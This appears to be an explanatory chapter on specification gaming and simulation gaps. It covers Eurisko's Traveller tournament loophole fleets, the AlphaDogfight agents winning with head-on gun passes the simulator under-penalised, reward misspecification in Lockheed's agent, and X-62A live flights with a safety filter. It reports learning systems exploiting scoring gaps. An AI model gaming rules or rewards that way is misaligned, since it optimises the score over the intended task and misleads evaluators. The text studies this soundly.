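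The only evidence for this tactic is Lenat's own account, given about 27 years after the event. His 1983 account of the second tournament mentions neither a rule about fleet agility nor ships that sink themselves, and Hobby Pages could not find a list of the 1982 fleet. His memory of the first fleet had also changed. A reader posting as jonoff noticed that Lenat's 2009 description gives the small ships no defence or mobility, whereas the 1984 article describes ships made slow and clumsy by heavy armour. The later version seems to combine the slow ships of 1981 with the unarmoured ships of 1982. The tactic is still plausible, since the rules could well have rewarded it, but Lenat's account is weaker evidence than the published fleet.

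### A strategy people missed, or costs the rules left out

Eurisko arguably found a sound strategy. Spending a fixed budget on many tough ships makes sense against an enemy with a few guns that each destroy one target at a time, and it requires no trick with the rules. The runner-up in 1981 evidently agreed, since he brought a similar but less extreme fleet without Eurisko's help. The other players had assumed that a space battle would resemble a naval one. *How David Beats Goliath* quotes Lenat's explanation that they filled the holes in the rules with realistic answers, while the program knew too little about the world to do so. On this view, the conventional players were at fault for obeying restrictions that the game did not contain.

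According to the errata to the combat rules, some human players also exploited the rules by building missile ships to use "emergency agility", an extra burst of evasion, all the time, which the designers had not intended. The correction stopped such ships from firing. It also replaced the crew rule, described there as "rather unrealistic", with one that divides a crew into equal sections.

The case against the strategy is that the tournament left out constraints a real commander would face. The players in the 1995 discussion noticed that none of Eurisko's ships could travel between stars without external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot the tanks off, withdraw, and wait about 30 days for the fleet's power plants to run out of fuel. This weakness did not matter in a single battle. In *What is a Safari Ship?*, a thread on a Traveller players' forum, contributors argue that a tournament in which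 fleets had to travel from one battle to the next, leaving crippled ships behind, would have led to a very different design.

The rules also restored fleets to full strength between rounds, which probably helped Eurisko even more. In Lenat's typical battle, 46 of Eurisko's 96 ships survived. At the rates of loss in the first exchange, those 46 would lose to a fresh conventional fleet of 20, which would have about 15 ships left. This overstates the disadvantage Eurisko would have faced in a real tournament without restoration, because its next opponent would have taken losses too, but it gives a rough idea of how much a win weakened Eurisko's fleet.

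The self-sinking ships, if the story is true, are the clearest case of the rules omitting a real drawback. Damaged ships slow down real fleets too, and navies have sunk their own. But they take the crew off first, and they can instead leave the ship behind with an escort. A rule that scores only the agility of the ships still afloat ignores both the crew and the option of an escort.

Only one part of the 1981 design underwent something like a before-and-after test. When the organisers banned repairs, the unhittable ship lost its value, so its advantage depended on the repair rule. No one seems to have tested the 75 armoured ships in the same way, and in most battles they won without needing the Wasps. Their advantage may have come partly from the odd way the game scored damage and partly from their numbers. There is no real space battle to compare with the game, so "unrealistic" here can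 only mean contrary to what players would expect or naval history would suggest.

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and that little of what it found would apply to real naval design. He did not mind, since his aim was to win the tournament. He thought the unrealistic rules helped, because human players had explored so little of what the rules allowed. After the second win, by Lenat's account, the organisers told him that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, and he stayed away.

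### Learning agents in military wargames

Military researchers have since used games for their own AI research. The Naval Postgraduate School in California has used Atlatl, a turn-based combat game on a hexagonal grid, in reinforcement learning research. In 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a project called Gamebreaker, which aimed to use AI to find what unbalances existing video games, including the tactics and rule changes that would unbalance them most. The project was in effect a deliberate search for the kind of discovery Eurisko had made.

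Neither project's existence is evidence that an agent has exploited a rule gap. An agent that wins at Atlatl may just be playing well, and a video game may be unbalanced for reasons unrelated to realism. Showing that an agent exploited a gap would require comparing results before and after changing the suspect rule.

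## AlphaDogfight 2020 and the head-on gun attack

The best-known public test of learned air combat was the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other, and the winner then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five fights. It won mainly with head-on gun attacks, in which an aircraft fires while it and its opponent fly towards each other. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to practise this attack on one another, and the simulator left out several of its dangers. Lockheed Martin, the runner-up, published the simulator's scoring rule and its own agent's rewards, so anyone can calculate the tactic's value under them.

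### Eight teams and one pilot

DARPA (2019) announced the Trials as a limited effort to automate one-on-one dogfights before a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). It hoped to attract developers from simulation and gaming as well as defence contractors. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, wrote practice opponents and ran the events. The eight teams were one large defence contractor, Lockheed Martin; Georgia Tech's research arm; Heron Systems; PhysicsAI; Aurora Flight Systems; SoarTech; EpiSci; and Perspecta Labs.

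Work began in September 2019. In the early rounds the programs kept flying into the ground, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation. By the second event, in January 2020, the leading agents were flying manoeuvres similar to the basic ones fighter pilots learn. The final ran from 18 to 20 August, online because of the pandemic, and the four best teams advanced to the last day.

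| Match on the last day | Kills |
|---|---|
| Heron Systems v Aurora (semi-final) | 17–2 |
| Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI (semi-final) | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems v Lockheed Martin (final) | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v the pilot "Banger" | 5–0 |
| Lockheed Martin v an Air Force pilot | 5–0 |

Matches between programs had 20 fights each, and those against a pilot had five. Over the whole event, Heron's agent killed other programs' aircraft 213 times and lost its own 16 times. Banger, whose real name DARPA withheld, had graduated from the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's advanced school for fighter pilots, but he never hit Heron's aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports a less well-known 5–0 win by Lockheed's agent, and describes the pilot it beat as a graduate of the same course. The organisers'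 account leaves out this win.

### What the simulator calculated

The simulation used the F-16 model in JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves and rotates in response to its controls. Each agent set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times a second. This was realistic by the standards of the field. Pope and colleagues point out that most earlier RL work on air combat either used much cruder physics or let the agent choose only from a set of ready-made manoeuvres.

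The sensors were far less realistic. Each agent received its opponent's position, velocity, orientation, rates of rotation and remaining health without noise, wherever the opponent was. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, called perceiving what the adversary is doing the most difficult part of a dogfight, because a pilot has to watch for minute changes that foreshadow the next move. The agents received some of these cues directly, such as the opponent's roll and rate of roll.

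Each aircraft started with full health, taken here as 1. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

The gun fired no bullets. An agent did damage whenever the opponent was inside its WEZ, a cone with a 2-degree aperture, or one degree to each side of the nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet the damage per second was

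D = (3000 − d) / 2500

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. At close range an agent could therefore destroy a healthy opponent in about a second. The rule ignored the direction of the attack, so a second of fire from in front counted exactly as much as a second from behind.

### One head-on pass

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 900 feet per second each, or about 530 knots. The distance between them shrinks by 1,800 feet every second, and they cross the whole WEZ in 1.4 seconds. If an agent keeps its gun on the opponent from 3,000 feet down to a distance x, adding up the damage along the way gives

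damage = (3000 − x)² / (2 × 2500 × 1800)

With perfect aim down to 500 feet, the pass removes about 0.69 of the opponent's health. Two such passes are enough to kill.

If the agent always places the opponent 30 feet to one side of its true line of flight, the error hardly matters at 3,000 feet, where the cone reaches 52 feet either side of its centre. The cone narrows as the aircraft close, and inside about 1,700 feet the error puts the opponent more than one degree off the gun's aim. Putting 1,719 feet into the formula gives damage of about 0.18, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure.

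This is an illustration with an invented closing speed and an invented error, and the result depends heavily on the kind of error. A radar or camera may be wrong by a fixed angle instead of a fixed distance. An error of half a degree would then not reduce the damage, since the opponent would stay inside the cone all the way in, but an error of one and a half degrees would reduce it to zero. An agent trained with noisy data might also learn to average its readings and recover some of the loss. Still, the arithmetic shows that the close part of the pass, where the simulator awarded the most damage, also required the most exact knowledge of the opponent's position. Half of the 0.69 comes from the last 730 feet, which take four tenths of a second.

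The opponent also does damage on the same pass. If both agents aim perfectly, each loses 0.69, and small differences in accuracy decide the fight. Ben Bell, a machine learning engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News that in the final both aircraft had their noses on each other and were doing damage, and that Heron won many of the fights when Lockheed's nose was off by one degree.

### Why Lockheed's agent learned to attack head-on

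Lockheed's agent consisted of four neural networks. Three could each fly the whole fight, and the fourth chose which of them had the controls, ten times a second. The "control zone" policy learned to get behind the opponent and stay there, while the aggressive and conservative shooters learned to get the gun on target. Pope and colleagues trained each with a different reward, and the difference explains the head-on attacks.

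Part of each reward depended on position. The control zone policy's reward took account of two angles: how far the agent's nose pointed away from the opponent, and how far the agent was from the spot directly behind the opponent's tail. The shooters' reward included only the angle of the nose. Working out the published formulas for three positions gives these rewards per step:

| Position of Lockheed's aircraft | Control zone policy | Shooter policies |
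|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent, nose on it | +1 | 0 |
| Head-on, nose on the opponent | −1 | 0 |
| Directly ahead of the opponent, flying away from it | −1 | −1 |

For a shooter, a head-on position was as good as one behind the opponent's tail and much easier to reach, because two aircraft that start a fight by turning towards each other are already head-on. The shooters therefore learned to attack from every side, including the front, as Pope and colleagues write. Both shooters also trained mostly from starting positions in which one aircraft already had the other in its WEZ.

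The engineers' shooter reward correctly followed the competition's scoring, which ignored the direction of a shot. The reward for their selector network also ignored the agent's position relative to the opponent's tail. They designed the control zone policy with advice from fighter pilots, who value the position behind an enemy because the enemy cannot shoot back and cannot easily escape. The selector learned to use both kinds of policy. Against the human pilot, the agent took shots from the front and the side, and it attacked from behind whenever he exposed his tail.

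### Why Lockheed's agent lost the final

Heron's agent flew the same kind of pass but pressed the attack to closer range. In most fights of the final, it destroyed Lockheed's aircraft in the opening exchange of head-on fire and survived with heavy damage. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent held its gun on the target 7 percent more often than Heron's did, but it fired from further away on average, so each hit did less damage. Lockheed's agent also tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet and turn for a better position in the next exchange, while Heron's kept attacking.

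Under the damage formula, that habit could lose an agent the fight. With perfect aim on both sides and the same closing speed of 1,800 feet per second, an agent that breaks off at 800 feet does 0.54 of damage and takes 0.69. It runs out of health about two-thirds of the way through the second pass, at roughly 1,340 feet, and its opponent survives with about 0.16. The fights in the final were messier, but Lockheed's team also saw the more persistent aircraft win narrowly.

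Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut taught the agent to turn away early. Fights often ended moments after the first hit, which gave the agent little experience in the WEZ, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to make the fights last longer. A pass that took 69 percent of an aircraft's health in the competition took 7 percent in training, so the position after the pass mattered more than the pass itself. The agent also did not know how much health its opponent had left, so it could turn away when one more hit would have killed the opponent.

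The reward formulas suggest another cause, which the paper does not mention. In training, the reward for having the gun on the opponent fell to half its value at 1,000 feet and to about 2 percent of it at 800 feet, although the simulator's damage was still rising at those distances. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stayed close to its full value down to about 500 feet. Inside 1,000 feet, trading fire therefore reduced the agent's reward, and turning away was better. This is closer to reward misspecification than to an exploit, because the training reward differed from the score that decided the match.

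Lockheed's team considers its agent's caution a virtue outside the tournament, where survival matters and head-on duels may not be acceptable. The team lost the final, so it has an interest in this view. But the result did depend heavily on the opening pass, since whenever Lockheed's aircraft survived that pass, the agent could generally gain and keep the better position.

### The 1,000-foot floor

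A rule that makes an aircraft lose if it flies too low could have produced a different exploit, in which an agent wins by luring its opponent below the altitude floor. Pope and colleagues reported results for 13 versions of their agent, each tested in 100 fights against each of three opponents. In 86 of the agents' 2,189 wins, or about 4 percent, the fight ended because the opponent went through the floor. The same was true of 8 of the 191 wins by the version that entered the final, and that version never hit the floor itself in its 300 test fights.

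Luring an enemy towards the ground is also an old tactic in real fights. Banger tried something like it in his fifth fight, diving in the hope of drawing Heron's agent low. The ground was probably a minor factor in the results, though it mattered more to weaker agents. One of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Rounding errors that changed the winner

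While preparing their agent for the competition, Lockheed's engineers found that the same fight could end differently on different computers. The graphics processors that ran the neural networks did not all round numbers the same way, so identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. This was sometimes enough to change who won.

The simulator recalculated everything 50 times a second, and each result fed into the next, so small differences could grow. A slightly different stick movement changes the aircraft's position, which changes the agent's observations and then its next stick movement. A difference of one millionth grows to about one after 20 doublings. If it doubled every half second, a rate chosen only for illustration, two nearly identical fights would be very different after ten seconds.

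The engineers responded by training the agent with its inputs truncated to six decimal places and its control movements to two. A discrepancy of a millionth changes a number truncated to two decimals only about once in 10,000 times, so the copies stay together far longer. The truncation apparently did not make the agent worse. In the 300 test fights, the last version before truncation won 111 more than it lost, and the first version with everything truncated won 116 more than it lost.

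This sensitivity to rounding could be evidence of an exploit, as with the Khepera robot of 1995, which learned to circle its arena only because its simulated turns repeated exactly. But the robot's whole behaviour broke down without exact repetition, while Lockheed's agent still won most of its fights, and rounding changed which ones it won. The sensitivity still limits what anyone can conclude from a single engagement or a set of five. Air, engines and sensors vary by far more than a millionth between flights, so only results over many fights would be likely to hold up outside the simulator.

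### What the simulator left out

Four omissions bear on the gun attack. Their effects differ, and not all of them favour a shot from in front.

- **Bullet flight.** Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a target that is crossing. In the Trials, damage began the instant the nose pointed at the opponent. This helped shots from the side most, because an aircraft coming straight at the gun needs little lead.
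- **Dispersion.** Real shells spread out. The fall in damage with distance may be a rough substitute for this, although the scoring rule still gave every moment in the cone a certain result where a real burst would often miss.
- **Ammunition.** The list of quantities that the simulator tracked includes fuel but no rounds. An F-16 carries about 500, enough for some five seconds of firing. Three or four head-on passes would use them up, so a real pilot could not spray at long range on the chance of a little damage.
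- **Collisions.** Pope and colleagues list the ways a fight could end, and a collision is not among them.

Collisions matter most. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent would fly at its opponent and veer away at the last moment, sometimes passing within 100 feet. It also described a danger unrelated to training, which is that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine.

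A rough calculation suggests how much of the tactic's value depended on ignoring this risk. Suppose the two aircraft are on an exact collision course at the same 1,800 feet per second, and both instantly enter 9g turns in opposite directions when they break off. The attacker then has to stop firing early enough for the turns to open a gap.

| Gap the pilots want when they pass | Distance at which they must break off | Damage done first |
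|---|---|---|
| None | fire down to 500 feet | 0.69 |
| 100 feet | about 1,060 feet | 0.42 |
| 500 feet | about 2,360 feet | 0.05 |

An aircraft that held its aim to 500 feet would have less than 0.3 seconds left before a collision. Even if both aircraft turned perfectly at 9g, their centres would be only about 22 feet apart when they passed, and an F-16's wings span about 33 feet. The top row is therefore close to a collision that the simulator did not register. Real aircraft take time to build up to 9g and may not both turn the right way, so the two lower rows make the attack look safer than it would be. The assumption of an exact collision course makes it look more dangerous, since an aircraft with a slight offset can hold its aim a little longer.

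### What the training rules say

The 500-foot gap in the table is the normal minimum distance between aircraft in practice dogfights under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), which was in force during the final. The same rules required attackers to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's angle from the target's tail, so a head-on attack is 180 degrees, and the ban covered everything within 45 degrees of the target's nose. The simulator's gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot in the Trials would have broken the rule. At a closing speed of 1,800 feet per second, a pilot would have had to stop the attack five seconds before the aircraft met.

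The rules also require each aircraft to clear to the right where possible when two approach head-on, and they require unrestricted manoeuvring to stay above 5,000 feet, well above the simulator's floor. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), which replaced the earlier document, kept the limits on gun attacks and on distance.

Banger had spent his career under these rules. DeMay and colleagues write that he used tactics like those of F-16 training but could not overcome Heron's accuracy. After four defeats he said that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. The agents had learned over a year that a head-on pass was the most productive part of a fight, while Banger had practised in a system that stopped the fight before such a pass could happen. This difference in preparation may explain some of the score, apart from anything unrealistic in the simulated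 gun.

### The "weird digital artifact"

Colonel Dan Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot who ran ACE for DARPA, raised the possibility that an exploit explained the result. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he said the agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. He added that the fights had included some peculiar behaviours, and that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed".

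Javorsek described a possibility he could not rule out, but he did not name an artifact, and neither do the organisers or Lockheed's engineers in their accounts. Nobody has published evidence like that which exposed Feldt's overflow or the hiders and seekers' box surfing, such as an impossible manoeuvre or an unexplained gain in energy. The peculiar behaviours may have been the head-on passes, which look strange to a pilot but don't require an error in the aerodynamics. A smaller error, in drag or turn rate for example, could still have gone unnoticed.

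The known problems were openly known from the start. DeMay and colleagues, who built the simulator, concede that the agents won with "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Perfect state information is an idealisation, and the missing collisions are a gap in the rules. Neither is the hidden bug that Javorsek had in mind, but both are directly relevant to the winning tactic.

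Javorsek also told Fortune (2020) that the results came with plenty of caveats and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Slides from the NDIA, a defence industry association, are less cautious. They cite the 5–0 score and treat it as beyond debate that pilots without AI help will lose to opponents who have it. They also call for increasingly realistic experiments, which for ACE meant live flights in real aircraft.

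The organisers could easily have tested whether Heron's win depended on the simulator's unrealistic features. They could have added noise to the opponent's position, counted collisions as losses for both sides, and replayed the final with the same agents, then again after retraining them. No such comparison has appeared. The closest evidence is Lockheed's remark that its agent usually got the upper hand once it had survived the opening pass. If that is right, a ban on head-on fire might have reversed the final. But Lockheed was the losing side, and the fights in which its aircraft survived the opening pass may have been the ones in which Heron's agent had already flown badly.

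### The case for the head-on attack

Heron's defenders reasonably reply that the training rules exist to keep pilots alive in peacetime, and that an enemy in a real war need not follow them. Lee, the F-35 instructor, said that a real engagement lacks such restrictions and that the enemy can always do something unexpected. Bell argued that a tactic can frighten human pilots and still be effective. On this view, pilots had neglected the head-on attack because they could not practise it safely, much as Eurisko's human rivals had neglected large fleets of cheap, armoured ships.

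Accurate aim is also partly a real advantage, since the agent's fast, steady control would carry over to a real cockpit. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander who assessed the fights for The War Zone listed the agent's accurate forward gunnery first among the things that struck him, and its efficient use of energy second. Good energy management, which means keeping enough speed and height for the next turn, does not depend on a generous gun model. The fifth fight supports this, because Banger survived the early passes with hard turns and dives, but Heron's agent still got behind him and killed him from inside 3,000 feet.

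It is unknown how much of the agent's accuracy would carry over to a real aircraft, because the simulator gave it steady control and perfect data about its opponent. Bell said the set-up put the pilot at a disadvantage, since a virtual reality headset is a poor substitute for looking around a real sky, while the program received full information instantly. The organisers tried to compensate by showing Banger distance and closing speed, and an icon that pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. Banger also had one unrealistic advantage, since he did not feel the 9g turns he flew in the fifth fight.

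The disagreement that better data could not settle is about how much risk is worth taking. Bell said that if the agent saw a 51 percent chance of a kill in a head-on approach, it would take it, because the training put equal weight on hurting the opponent and on staying safe. Suppose a kill is worth 1 and losing one's own aircraft costs w. Attacking pays when the probability of winning, p, satisfies

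p > w / (1 + w)

If the weights are equal, w = 1 and anything above 50 percent is good enough. A commander who values a trained pilot and a modern fighter nine times as much as the enemy's aircraft would want better than 90 percent. Bell said that Heron could make its agent more cautious, which amounts to raising w.

For an uncrewed aircraft, the same formula favours attack. The writer Peter Singer suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be useful as sacrificial lambs, drawing fire away from people. For a cheap drone against an expensive fighter, w might be a quarter, so a one-in-five chance would be enough. The Trials can't be used to estimate p for that decision, because Heron's odds came from simulated fights in which positions were known exactly and near-collisions did no harm.

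## The X-62A flights and what changed outside the simulator

ACE, the DARPA programme that the 2020 Trials prepared for, put learned agents into a real fighter in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School in California can program to handle like other aircraft. Engineers had recently added a system that lets an agent fly it, and a safety pilot sat in the cockpit, ready to take over. The flights are good evidence that agents trained in simulation can fly a fighter through hard manoeuvres, but much weaker evidence on whether the agents' tactics depended on their simulators, because DARPA and the Air Force have published almost no results.

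### Twelve flights in December 2022

ACE had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then ran the programme, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the X-62A let his team skip that stage and save a year or more. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the agents.

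ACE shared the aircraft with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), whose own agents flew one-on-one fights beyond visual range. AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023) gives a total of 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. ACE's agents fought at close range with a real engine and control surfaces in real air, but their opponents and weapons existed only in software.

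Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he thought normal for a first move from simulation to flight. He did not say what differed. The engine might have responded a little late, or a manoeuvre that worked in the simulator might have failed. A policy that relied heavily on an error in the simulator's aerodynamics would probably have flown badly enough to count as a major issue, but one that relied on it less could have produced only the kind of differences he described.

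An official at AFRL said the X-62A's safety system let the team change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. This helped fix problems. But by the time the agents flew against a human opponent, their developers had had nine months to adjust them to the real aircraft, so their performance does not show how well the original simulator had prepared them.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

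After more flights in April 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for two weeks that September, according to Defense News. The X-62A started some of the fights at a disadvantage. In a video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen of the Test Pilot School said the agents first defended, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

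The 1,200 miles per hour is probably the speed at which the two aircraft approached each other, since an F-16 flying that fast could not dogfight. Each would then have been flying at about 600 miles per hour. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports a similar speed for the X-62A, which flew Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet.

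*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force release, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. A learned policy is a long list of numbers rather than lines of code, so most of the changes were probably to the software around the agents, such as the connection to the aircraft and the safety rules. The total indicates a lot of reworking, but not how much of it corrected mistakes learned in the simulator. It is also unclear whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. Defense News counts them in the 21, while Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before them.

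Two pilots rode in the X-62A, monitored its systems and switched between agents. They never had to take over during the dogfights, which is evidence that the agents could keep to the safety rules against a live aircraft. Hefron and Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, declined to say how often the agents beat the F-16. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that Hefron cited security classification and said the tests had concentrated on safety.

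Without a published score from the real flights, nobody outside the programme can calculate the sim-to-real gap. Even a published score would have been imprecise unless it covered many fights. For example, an agent that won 15 of 20 fights could plausibly have a true win rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent.

### How the safety limits changed the fight

*Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI's own case study of its X-62A work, lists two of the limits that stopped a fight when crossed. The aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet apart. In the 2020 Trials, the altitude floor was 1,000 feet and collisions did not count.

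The higher floor reduces how much height an agent can exchange for speed. An agent that starts a fight at 15,000 feet can dive 5,000 feet instead of 14,000. The separation limit has a larger effect because it removes most of the value of the head-on gun attack. At the closing speed and 9g turns assumed earlier for the Trials, two aircraft that must pass 1,000 feet apart have to begin turning while they are more than 3,000 feet apart. To pass 2,000 feet apart, they have to begin at more than 4,000 feet. Both distances are outside the range of the simulated gun, so neither pass would do any damage under the 2020 scoring rule.

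An aircraft that approached slightly to one side might still get a brief shot. The gun rule that ACE used in 2023 is not public, and the Air Force's training rules on head-on gun attacks may have been stricter. Either way, the nose-to-nose passes over California tested whether an agent could fly them safely and did not repeat the tactic that had won the Trials.

Another change concerned how hard the agents could turn. Hefron said that the simulations in which agents had beaten pilots contained no rules to stop them exceeding the F-16's structural limits. The engineers added those rules shortly before live flying began. In a level turn at speed v, pulling n times the force of gravity, an aircraft flies a circle of radius

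R = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

so an agent that could pull 12g would turn in a circle about a quarter smaller than at 9g, the usual limit for an F-16. In a dogfight such an exploit would be a large advantage.

It is unknown whether the agents used this freedom. A real F-16's flight control computer limits the pull to about 9g, and a simulator that accurately copied the computer would have left little to gain. But the engineers had agents from before and after the change, so they could have compared the agents' win rates against the same opponents. DARPA has not published such a comparison.

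### The agent that closed in too fast

The most specific public example of a behaviour that changed after flight testing comes from a case study by Shield AI, which sells software that flies military aircraft. Chris Graham, the engineer who wrote it, was one of the leaders of the company's X-62A work, so the case study is a vendor's description of its own success.

Shield AI trained its agents in millions of simulated dogfights a day, matching the best ones against increasingly capable opponents. Before an agent could fly, the company expected it to win more than 90 percent of the fights it started with the advantage and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls and how accurately it aimed.

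During early flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. The engineers added the rule to training, and Graham reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

A hypothetical example shows why such a rule helps. If an attacker closes on a target from behind at a steady 100 knots, it covers the distance from 3,000 to 500 feet in about 15 seconds. Three seconds later it flies past the target and into its line of fire. If the attacker instead reduces its closing speed in proportion to the distance, to 33 knots at 1,000 feet and 17 knots at 500, the approach takes about 32 seconds, so it has about twice as long to aim and can stay behind the target.

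The agent's rushed approach could have been an exploit. If the simulated aircraft could slow down more sharply than a real F-16, or aim more steadily while closing fast, rushing would have scored well only in simulation. Graham cites the episode as an example of how simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". The gain in precision also suggests a flaw in the simulator, because an agent rewarded for accurate shooting in a faithful simulation should have had a reason to slow down without being told.

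A gap in the simulator's rules would explain the behaviour equally well. If the simulator ignored near-collisions, as the one in the Trials did, a fast approach carried no risk for the agent. Or the simulator may have been accurate but the reward misspecified, so that it gave too much weight to a quick kill and too little to a controlled approach.

Shield AI has not identified an unrealistic simulator feature behind the agent's behaviour, so nobody can test whether the behaviour was an exploit. The company says it changed what the agent was allowed to do in training, but does not say whether it also changed the simulated physics. A missing rule or a poorly designed reward is a better guess than an exploit, because the pilots objected to the agent's aggression and Shield AI responded by adding a constraint. Flying the old and new agents in both the simulator and the air would help determine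 the cause.

| Result of the comparison | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old agent does better in the simulator and worse in the air | The simulator overrated fast approaches, so the behaviour was an exploit |
| The new agent does better in both | The reward was poor, or training had not yet found the better approach |
| The old agent gets more kills in both but makes dangerous passes | The rules or the reward did not charge the agent for the risk |

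The constraint could also have hidden an error in the simulator's physics. If the simulator models fast approaches badly, an agent that no longer closes in fast would not expose the error, but a later agent could still exploit it.

### How a runtime safety filter works

In September 2024 the Test Pilot School used the X-62A to test a different way of enforcing limits, a runtime safety filter, which is separate software that overrides a policy's commands when they would break a set limit. Many such systems take over completely and fly a preset escape manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that takes control gradually. Andrew Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that turns this research into products.

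Their method uses a control barrier function, which assigns each state of the aircraft a number that is positive while the aircraft can still stay within its limits and zero at the edge. Checking the limits at the present moment is not enough. An aircraft 500 feet above its floor in a steep dive has not broken the limit yet, but it may no longer be able to avoid doing so. The filter therefore repeats these steps throughout the flight:

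1. It reads the aircraft's bank, pitch, heading, position, height, roll rate and g-force.
2. It predicts what would happen over the next T seconds if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now. On the X-62A this was a level 180-degree turn.
3. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path. For a floor, the margin h is the height above it. The filter also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn.
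4. It converts the result into a blending weight, λ, between 0 and 1.
5. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command in proportion to λ and sends the result to the flight controls.

If x(θ) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup turn, and h_b is a function that is zero or more once the turn is complete, the number calculated in step 3 is

h_I = min{ h_b(x(T)), the smallest h(x(θ)) for θ from 0 to T }

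and the last two steps are

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h_I))

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The constant β sets how close to the limit the filter begins to act. In an invented example, β is 0.01 per foot, the pilot asks for 0.5g to descend, and the backup turn needs 2g.

| Smallest predicted margin | λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.01 | 0.5g |
| 100 feet | 0.37 | 1.1g |
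| 20 feet | 0.82 | 1.7g |
| 0 feet | 1 | 2g |

The guarantee follows from the last row. At the edge of the safe region, the filter flies only the backup turn, which can still keep the aircraft within its limits. An aircraft that starts inside the region therefore cannot leave it, provided it behaves as the equations predict.

Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September. A human pilot was at the controls for all of them and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to push down through the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. In other tests the filter banked the aircraft to fly along the edge of forbidden airspace while the pilot tried to roll towards it.

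For g-forces, the researchers used a simpler method, capping the command between 0.2 and 4g. The measured force still exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. Their model assumed that the aircraft responds to a command with a simple lag, but the real controls are more complicated. The filter meant to guarantee safety therefore had its own reality gap. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point, leaves out wind and assumes that the nose always points exactly along the flight path. The researchers suggest that a somewhat stricter cap on the command would have compensated for the error.

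The tests also exposed problems that matter more for a dogfight. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter began to act further from the floor than it needed to. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. At the same speed, an F-16 limited to 4g has a turning circle more than twice as wide as it would at 9g. The filter did not handle collision avoidance with other aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues leave for future work.

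None of the 14 test points involved a learned agent. If an agent trained without the filter, its commands would sometimes have no effect in flight, which is another difference from its simulator. An agent that trained with the filter might learn to dive at the floor at full speed, because the filter would always pull it out. A filter also doesn't stop a tactic that stays within the limits but would fail in a real fight.

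### Perfect information in a real aircraft

The X-62A flew in real air, but its flights kept one of the simulator's most important idealisations. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the agent received its opponent's state directly instead of having to find the opponent with radar or a camera. That state might contain fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could deliver megabits of data every second. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, also notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries.

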